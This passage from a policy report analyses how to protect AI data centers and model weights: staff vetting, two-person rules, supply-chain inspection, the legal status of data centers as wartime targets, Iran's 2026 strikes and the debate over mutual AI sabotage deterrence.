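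Training is also less self-contained than the argument suggests. Some methods have the model practice on live websites and software, which an isolated campus would have to simulate, and the largest training runs may soon need several sites. Engineers may also find safer ways to serve customers. RAND recommends developing sealed devices that hold the weights and release only answers, and the draft suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its replies so that less data has to leave.

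For now, the Air Force's sites are poor candidates for SL5 because they will mainly serve commercial customers. An owner who wanted to train models at SL5 and serve customers on the same campus would have to put the training halls on an isolated network and the rest on an ordinary one, and keep each new model on the isolated network until its release.

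## Risks from staff, contractors and suppliers

If a campus is not connected to the internet, most attackers need help from someone who works there, helped build it or supplied its equipment. These people have different opportunities to help an attacker, so a check that works for engineers may do little to reduce the risk from construction crews or tampered circuit boards.

### Who has access and what they could do

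The main risk from operating staff is theft, because engineers and administrators handle model weights, code and designs every day. In the best-known case, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took thousands of pages about the company's AI infrastructure, including hardware blueprints. In 2023 he founded a Chinese company that proposed to train large AI models, according to Business Today (2026). Prosecutors said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China.

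A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the judge later threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that he was sentenced to one year less a day and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The thousands of pages he stole take up far less space than a model's weights, so a limit on outgoing data would barely have slowed him.

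Technicians who run the power and cooling equipment may have less to steal but could do more damage. The organization that writes the grid's reliability rules gave insiders the highest threat rating in its January 2026 assessment, according to the American Security Project.

The thousands of temporary workers who build a campus leave before it holds any valuable models, so the main worry is what they might hide in it. In the 1980s, American inspectors found that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of the new US embassy in Moscow. The United States eventually replaced the top floors, using American workers and materials. No similar case at an AI data center is publicly known.

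Suppliers could hide devices that steal data or break equipment on command. The American Security Project names Chinese companies that sell circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid cooling parts to American technology firms, but it cites no case of a planted device. In September 2024, Israel showed that such an attack can work when pagers it had secretly filled with explosives blew up in Lebanon.

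### Background checks and clearances

An ordinary employer can check a candidate's identity, criminal record and previous jobs. A security clearance goes further. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about matters such as foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators then check the answers, and an official decides whether to trust the applicant. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported these average times for defense contractors' staff in September 2026:

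| Clearance | Start of case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

The Energy Department runs its own clearance system, in which a Q clearance roughly corresponds to Top Secret. Its Top Secret-level cases took 144 to 174 days in fiscal 2024, according to ClearanceJobs. The actual times may be longer, because the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that much of the government's data for 2020 to 2024 understated waiting times.

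The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of workers going through federal vetting can start after a preliminary check, before the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. A developer could also let new staff start after a preliminary check, but keep them away from the model weights until their vetting was complete.

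Security clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably 98 percent of the time, according to NISPPAC (2026), a committee of government and industry representatives that advises on contractor security. This low rejection rate does not prove that clearances are useless, because some unsuitable people probably never apply. But some cleared people have caused very large leaks. Edward Snowden, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, copied a huge number of National Security Agency files in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with the same level of clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. Air Force investigators found that members of his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and had failed to report it fully.

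The government has since replaced most scheduled reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers search for new arrests, debts and other warning signs. The Performance Accountability Council reports that these searches find useful information nobody had disclosed. But the backlog of alerts for investigators to resolve rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, so a warning might not lead to action in time.

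### The Energy Department's reliability program

The Energy Department does more to watch people in its most sensitive nuclear jobs. Its Human Reliability Program looks for illness, addiction or stress that could make a trusted person dangerous. Under eCFR's *§ 712.11 General requirements for HRP certification*, from the online edition of federal regulations, each person needs a Q clearance and yearly instruction. The review then goes through four steps:

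1. A supervisor reviews the person's behavior at work.
2. Medical staff carry out an assessment, including a psychological evaluation.
3. A manager considers the results and recommends whether to certify the person.
4. A security specialist checks the person's file and resolves any concerns.

The psychological evaluation includes a written or similar test every three years, according to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*. The rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, also requires random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year.

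Annual reviews by a supervisor might have helped with Teixeira, whose colleagues saw the warning signs. They would do less against a healthy, sober engineer who wanted to start a rival company. A private employer would also have difficulty copying the program, because American disability law limits the medical examinations employers can require.

### Two-person rules and the SL5 draft

Under a two-person rule, nobody can perform a sensitive task alone. The military uses it for nuclear weapons, and the National Security Agency extended it to system administrators after Snowden's leak. If one employee in 1,000 would betray the company, about one in a million randomly chosen pairs would consist of two traitors. Real pairs offer less protection, because a spy can recruit a friend or wait until a bored partner looks away.

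The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to direct custody of model weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government form but checked only against sources a company can lawfully use.

| Sensitivity level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Nondisclosure agreement; periodic criminal checks |
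| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and references; notice of travel |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at level 5 may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including a manufacturer's repair technician, needs a level 5 escort throughout, and the company logs what the visitor does. Operations on the weights need two people's approval, which the company can enforce by splitting an encryption key between them.

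Escorting would be a lot of work at the reference campus, which would hold about 256,000 chips. At the fault rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the campus would have about 120 unexpected interruptions a day. If a quarter of these needed a repair by hand, pairs of staff would have to go in 30 times a day. Keeping one pair in each of seven buildings around the clock would take about 70 people, assuming five per position, and cost $14 million a year at $200,000 per person.

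Limiting access also reduces the number of people who need the strictest checks. For example, a technician can replace pumps without a password for the research network, and a researcher can send questions to a model without permission to copy its weights.

### Inspecting deliveries

Before accepting AI chips, the owner would test a sample to confirm that their security features work. The SL5 draft also calls for inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Owners must keep a list of suppliers, assess them continuously and pass the security rules down to subcontractors.

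Inspecting a random sample of racks is much more likely to detect widespread tampering than a single hidden device. Suppose an owner inspects 300 of the campus's 3,557 racks and always recognizes tampering. If an attacker has altered 36 racks, about 1 percent, the chance of finding at least one is 96 percent. If the attacker has altered only one, the chance is 8 percent. A saboteur who wants to stop the whole campus may need to alter many racks, while a spy may need only one. Isolating the network helps protect against spying because a hidden device then has no easy way to send data out.

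### Supervising construction

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on the intelligence agencies' construction rules instead of a separate vetting system for building crews. Those rules call for a written security plan and a site security manager. Inside the United States, they generally limit work on secure rooms to American companies using citizens or permanent residents. The draft adopts only an "applicable subset" of the rules and does not specify whether it includes this limit.

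An owner could let ordinary crews pour foundations and put up the outer walls, and save the strictest checks for people who close up the walls, lay cables and install equipment in the protected rooms. Inspectors could photograph each wall before workers seal it and scan the rooms for transmitters before the servers arrive.

If a site with 3,000 workers had one supervisor for every ten, at $150,000 each, supervision would cost $45 million a year, or 0.09 percent of the reference campus's price. Getting Secret clearances for all 3,000 workers would be harder, because people join and leave a building site faster than the government finishes a clearance.

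### Whether these controls reach a commercial tenant

The government does not automatically vet people who work at data centers on federal land. The American Security Project found no federal requirement that people with access to AI data centers have clearances or background checks. Commercial clouds that host federal AI systems must follow the government's cloud security rules, but a company training its own model does not have to. People who pass through a base's gates need an identity and record check, which is much less thorough than the vetting for a clearance. If the Air Force moves its fence so that a data center is outside it, the tenant's staff may not need even that check.

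RAND explains that a tenant's staff can get security clearances only if a government agency sponsors them and they need classified information for official duties. Staff who run the Army's servers at Fort Bliss could qualify, but those who run Carlyle's commercial servers probably could not.

The Energy Department's reliability program is even less likely to apply. It covers the department's employees, contractors and subcontractors in designated jobs, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 712.2 Applicability* (2010). It deals with access to nuclear explosives or the most sensitive class of nuclear material, according to eCFR's *§ 712.3 Definitions*, and racks of chips don't fall into either category.

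In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include help with vetting staff and with the physical security of data centers. Developers could use this help whether they build on federal or private land. An agency could still make vetting a term of a lease, and Congress could require it everywhere, just as it lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission require vetting at privately owned nuclear power plants.

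### What vetting costs

Delays in granting clearances would cost more than the investigations. At an assumed $6,000 each, 300 Top Secret investigations would cost $1.8 million. Paying all 300 people salaries of $200,000 a year while they sat idle for 243 days would cost $40 million, which is still less than the cost of a two-day outage at the reference campus. The owner could avoid most of that idle pay by applying for the clearances during construction.

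Delaying the whole campus by 243 days would be much worse, since it would postpone about $5.7 billion of computing. The greater risk of such a delay may come from approving the secure rooms, because NISPPAC reports that the government takes 12 to 18 months to accredit secure facilities. The SL5 draft would avoid this wait by having a company's own security chief approve the rooms.

The Defense Department told NISPPAC that an Air Force pilot program had cut the time it takes to give cleared contractors access to especially sensitive intelligence by 60 to 80 percent, recovering about $100 million a year in lost work.

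### Foreign-born researchers

Requiring security clearances would drastically shrink the pool of AI researchers, because clearances are open almost exclusively to American citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of them are now citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer than 70 percent. In another count, 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China.

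In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a license to give any foreign person access to two of Anthropic's models, so the company cut off access for its customers and its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

Citizenship is also a poor test of loyalty. Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, received 46 months in prison for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the Justice Department. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer.

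Just Security recommends matching staff screening to the job. Most staff would need only a basic screening, people who test unreleased models would also answer questions about their foreign ties, and the few who can move model weights would face the closest scrutiny. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar system but have not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

State law also complicates background checks. If an employer hires an outside firm for certain background investigations, California requires the employer to tell the candidate and offer them a copy of the report. The report could show a suspected spy what investigators know. To avoid this, federal agencies could withhold the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation.

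### Strict vetting and competition

Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security if left alone, because they bear only part of the harm from a stolen or corrupted model. A developer that paid for strict vetting while its rivals did not would also hire more slowly and could lose good researchers to them. RAND found that oversight bodies in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries introduced common rules because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

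A rule that applied to all American developers would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, but Chinese developers would not have to follow it. If the rule drove foreign researchers out of American companies, some would probably go to China, and the United States could lose more knowledge that way than through theft. This is a strong objection to requiring all research staff to be citizens. It is a much weaker objection to closely vetting the 70 or so people who could enter the protected rooms unescorted, because most of them would be technicians and system administrators.

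## How protection and military siting change an enemy's choices

The break-even test leaves out how an enemy may respond to where a company builds and how well it protects the site. Building on military land might give the enemy a legal reason to attack, and heavy protection might lead it to strike before construction is finished.

### What makes a data center a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, an enemy may attack military objectives but not civilian objects. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for a military objective. An object must meet both:

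1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

"Use" means what the object does now, and "purpose" means what someone intends to do with it later. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but the same rules bind them as customary law, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a March 2026 legal analysis. Even when the target is a military objective, an attacker must take feasible precautions and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain.

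The argument that an enemy may attack a data center because it is on a military base relies on the word "location" in the first condition. Moffet and Travers (2026) come close to this view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, writing that a data center may be a military objective because it is enclosed in a secure military area, though their example is a data center placed there to process data for nearby forces.

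That reasoning is weak for a tenant with only commercial customers. "Location" refers to places whose position matters to the fighting, such as a bridge on a supply route. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a primer from July 2026, adds that an attacker must judge each structure separately, even if they all belong to one compound. A data hall that serves only retailers does not help an air force just because it is near a runway. Still, lawyers disagree about how to treat civilian buildings on a military base, so the tenant is only probably protected. An enemy could also lawfully bomb a hangar next door and damage the data hall by accident.

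The terms of a lease can matter more than the site's location. At Fort Bliss, the Army plans to use part of the computing for drone warfare and targeting, which would easily meet the first condition. In its nine-base offer, the Army wants developers' power plants to keep the bases running through an outage. According to the July primer, a power plant that supplies a command post contributes to military action even if civilians use most of its output. The developer's plant could therefore become a military objective even if the data center beside it is civilian, and the data center would lose its power if an enemy destroyed the plant.

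Protecting a site can also give an enemy evidence that it is a military target. Before a commander can use the newest authority to stop drones over a tenant's site, the Defense Secretary must find the site "critical to the national defense". That finding would not by itself make the site a lawful target, but the government would struggle to argue that the site was purely civilian.

### Military software and mixed sites

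A data center on private land can be a military objective if it does military work. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, served by data centers in Des Moines and northern Virginia. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data center used solely or mainly for military applications is targetable.

A harder case is an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana, which helped to train Anthropic's Claude. The US military reportedly used Claude to speed up its air strikes on Iran. Kalpouzos said the site could be targetable if it was currently training the model for military operations, for example by improving how it classifies objects, but that past training would not be enough. Just Security's March analysis reaches the same conclusion about past training. The reference campus could therefore become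 a military objective when such training started and a civilian object again when it finished, without anyone outside knowing.

Many sites do both military and civilian work. Suppose the Army rents space in one of the reference campus's seven buildings. Under the majority view, that whole building is a military objective, even if the Army uses only a tenth of its racks. The other six buildings remain civilian. A substation that supplied all seven would probably be a military objective too, because the Army's servers depend on it.

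Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker weighing civilian harm must count damage to civilian servers in an Army building. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker may leave them out, because the building is a single object that can't be bombed in part. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that they must be counted. The US position would thus make it easier for an enemy to justify bombing an American data center that houses both military and civilian servers.

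Moffet and Travers take a stricter view. They argue that explosives cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building, so a strike on the building may be indiscriminate and unlawful. By contrast, *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), accepts that a mixed data center may be a legitimate target if it meets both conditions, but warns that such strikes can widen a war.

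Governments have a duty to reduce this danger by keeping military and civilian computing apart where feasible. South Korea has a separate military data center, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. The Army could similarly put its servers at Fort Bliss in their own building, with their own power and cooling. But *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) cautions that many technology companies cannot yet separate the two kinds of work, especially when a military customer buys an ordinary commercial service.

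### Iran's reasons for attacking Amazon

Iran claimed a military reason for the March strikes. Kahn reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Hickey and colleagues report another claim that the American military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

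The first explanation would not justify an attack even if true, because an attacker must establish that an object is military before attacking it. The prevailing rule is to presume that an object is civilian when in doubt. The second explanation could make an attack lawful if true, but Iran has published no evidence for it. It is also somewhat unlikely, because American rules require contractors to keep military cloud data inside the United States or on military premises unless an official approves an exception.

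Moffet and Travers conclude that the strikes were likely war crimes. According to Just Security's March analysis, the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but too little is public for a definite verdict. This more cautious view is better supported, because the sites could have had secret military contracts. American and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5.

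Iran then named targets by their owners. On March 11 the Tasnim news agency listed dozens of sites in the region, including Microsoft and Google data centers, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The Revolutionary Guards declared that facilities in the region linked to 18 American technology companies, including Cisco, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft, were legitimate targets, according to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the test for a legitimate target applies to each building, not to the company that owns it. Even if the company has a Pentagon contract, a building qualifies only if it does military work.

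By late November, Iran was giving an economic reason for attacking data centers. Mohsen Rezaei, its security chief, threatened to cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by hitting US-linked data centers in the Middle East if Washington ordered new strikes (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). Most lawyers would reject that reason, because economic harm is not a military advantage. But the United States is in a poor position to object, because it holds that an enemy's "war-sustaining" industries, such as oil exports that pay for a war, can be lawful targets. Iran could try to extend that argument to American AI companies, although most countries reject it even for oil.

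Iran struck Amazon's commercial sites without showing that they met the legal test for a military target, so civilian status offers limited protection against an enemy like Iran. Iran also attacked American bases. A data center on a base would share the risk of attacks aimed at the base, even if the data center itself were not a lawful target.

### The case for leaving AI projects vulnerable

Hardening a site against attack is usually meant to discourage attackers. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that some vulnerability could help keep the peace. They were writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Their argument has four steps:

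1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage such a project than let it succeed.
3. They are able to, through covert action, cyberattacks or physical strikes.
4. Knowing this, each country avoids a bid for dominance.

The paper calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It recommends that countries agree on what would provoke sabotage, allow some inspection of their data centers, and build them far from cities to limit casualties. By that last standard, Dugway's desert is a better place for a large AI data center than the edge of El Paso.

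Strong protection weakens the third step. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is critical of MAIM, argues that if AI projects could resist hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and firing missiles at a nuclear power risks nuclear war. SL5 security would push a rival toward relying on missiles.

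Hardening could also prompt an early strike, because a rival might attack while a strike is more likely to work. Suppose the rival can strike now or wait to see whether the project becomes dangerous. Let q be the chance that the project becomes dangerous, L the rival's loss if it then succeeds, and C the harm to the rival from attacking, including retaliation. A strike works with probability s₀ now and s₁ after hardening.

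- Striking now costs C + q(1 − s₀)L on average.
- Waiting, and striking only if necessary, costs q[C + (1 − s₁)L].

The rival does better to strike now when C(1 − q) < qL(s₀ − s₁). If q is 20 percent and hardening cuts a strike's chance of success from 80 to 20 percent, striking early is better whenever C is less than 15 percent of L. If hardening does not change the chance of success, s₀ equals s₁ and waiting is always better. This comparison assumes that the rival would recognize the danger in time to act.

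In this model, the dangerous period runs from the announcement of the protection to its completion. Burial is a particular problem because it is slow and satellites can see the excavation. A company that included the protection in its original design would give a rival less reason to hurry, because no AI project would run at the site while it was still vulnerable. The rival could still attack during construction if it expected the finished site to be dangerous.

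Ordinary protection poses much less of a problem. Fences, vetting and spare transformers hinder criminals and lone saboteurs, but a major power could still disable a campus. A country that wanted to keep MAIM workable could therefore protect its data centers from everyone except rival states.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that a threat to sabotage AI projects would be clear or believable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A country could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals may be unable to see each other's progress reliably. *Refining MAIM*, by the AI safety research institute MIRI, concludes that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions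 for stable deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, is a usable red line. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the line is.

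Wildeford and Delaney, who criticize MAIM, use the same American nuclear policy to argue that China might be afraid to sabotage a US project at all. In the alternative they describe, the United States hardens its projects, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This objection is strong if AI development is spread over many sites, but weaker if the most advanced training happens at only a few. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks shows that a state can sometimes hit several guarded sites deep inside another country without missiles.

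Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and actively defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody can gain by striking first. He thinks the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could disarm the other, not because each was ready to sabotage the other's weapons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict.

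Hendrycks and Khoja argue that hardening data centers would take time and money a country could have spent on research. They add that if the country went ahead anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. They attribute instability to the race to superintelligence itself, and argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would give rivals a more orderly way to respond.

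The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many uneven steps over a long period, in which case no single project would be worth a war and protecting one would do little harm. Hendrycks and Khoja think a short lead could become overwhelming once AI does the research, which would make L very large and a closing window more dangerous. The 2026 strikes cannot settle this, because Iran and Ukraine attacked data centers during wars that had already begun, and neither claimed to be stopping a rival from building superintelligence.

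The closest precedent is the bombing of Iran's nuclear program, which Hendrycks and Khoja cite as an example of preemption. Putting the Fordow plant inside a mountain did not deter that attack. But Fordow is a single case, and anyone attacking an American data center would face a nuclear-armed country.

### Whether protection moves the attack elsewhere

If one campus becomes too hard to attack, attackers who want to hurt a country's AI industry could attack another, or look for a weaker part of the system that supports the first. How likely that is depends on what they want and what else they can reach.

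A rival government has the most alternatives. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, which would eventually slow a buried campus without attacking it. A rival could also steal model weights, which Wildeford and Delaney note might let China keep up with the United States even if its own AI industry could not. In that case, SL5 security would remove one peaceful way for China to keep up and might make sabotage more tempting.

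If Iran mainly wanted to cause economic damage, it would gain less from stealing model weights, but it could cut undersea cables. In October, its security chief named undersea cables and data centers as targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Kahn reports that 17 undersea cables pass through the Red Sea.

An enemy could also attack staff, whom a data center's guards would not protect at home. The law of war protects civilian employees from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. The Red Cross interprets this as an act that is likely to cause military harm directly and is meant to help one side against the other. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy might apply this to an engineer refining a model that identifies targets.

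*AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that an enemy could use the quieter method of stirring up existing local opposition to data centers and the power and water projects they need. After Rezaei's threat, some Americans suggested that Iran attack their local data centers instead, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026). No source cited here shows a foreign government running such a campaign, and residents near Fort Bliss and Dugway have their own reasons to object.

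These arguments don't establish that protecting data centers has moved attacks elsewhere. The best evidence of displacement comes from terrorism. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that airport metal detectors, introduced in 1973, reduced hijackings but were followed by more hostage-taking of other kinds. There is no comparable evidence for data centers. Ukraine hit one Yandex site after another, but nobody had strengthened the first, so protection did not drive Ukraine to the next. Iran has attacked bases, power plants, desalination plants and data centers in the same war, so it appears to add targets as well as switch between them.

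Some evidence also suggests that attackers persist. If Ukraine's energy minister was right that some transformer shelters survived repeated drone hits, Russia kept attacking protected equipment with drones it could have used on other targets. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, lists using up air defense stocks among the likely purposes of Iran's strikes. An attacker with that aim might deliberately choose a defended site.

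Displacement matters more to the government than to an owner. In the earlier example, a measure that costs $100 million a year saves the owner $2.5 billion per attack, so it breaks even at a 4 percent yearly chance of attack. If attackers then cause 60 percent of the prevented damage at someone else's campus, the country saves only $1 billion per attack, and the break-even chance rises to 10 percent. This is a reason to spend public money on measures that protect many sites at once, such as sharing spare transformers or catching attackers before they launch.

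### Whether the strikes changed Gulf investment

Iran had not scared investors away from the Gulf by May, if that was its aim, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026). Soliman, a fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that the region still has long-term government funding, cheap energy and a good location for serving users in South Asia and East Africa. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were planning a combined 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing.

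Soliman's evidence is mostly what investors and officials said. The Emirati ambassador to Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology, and the investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar. Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, reports that speakers at a forum in June similarly said major companies "aren't going to walk away". These people had reasons to sound confident. Soliman also found that the big American cloud companies mostly said nothing about their plans and that some were waiting to see what happened.

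The Emirati revision in September supports part of Soliman's case. The first phase of the AI campus was still going ahead, with 200 megawatts due to start operating in 2026. But the plan to disperse the rest came after Iran had named the campus as a target, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). The headline on Combs's article, that Emirati plans were "unaffected", was therefore soon out of date. The new design fits Soliman's recommendation of dispersed and hardened sites, but it also shows that the attacks had an effect.

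Iran seems to have changed where and how the Emirates build data centers without deterring them from building. The full effect on investment is harder to judge, because companies rarely announce projects they decide not to start and nobody has published the cost of the redesign. Daniel Benaim, a former Biden administration official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the conflict an economic earthquake for Gulf states that had long presented themselves as safe havens.

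Continued building also gives Iran more to threaten. Rezaei's November warning covered American companies' data centers still under construction, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*.
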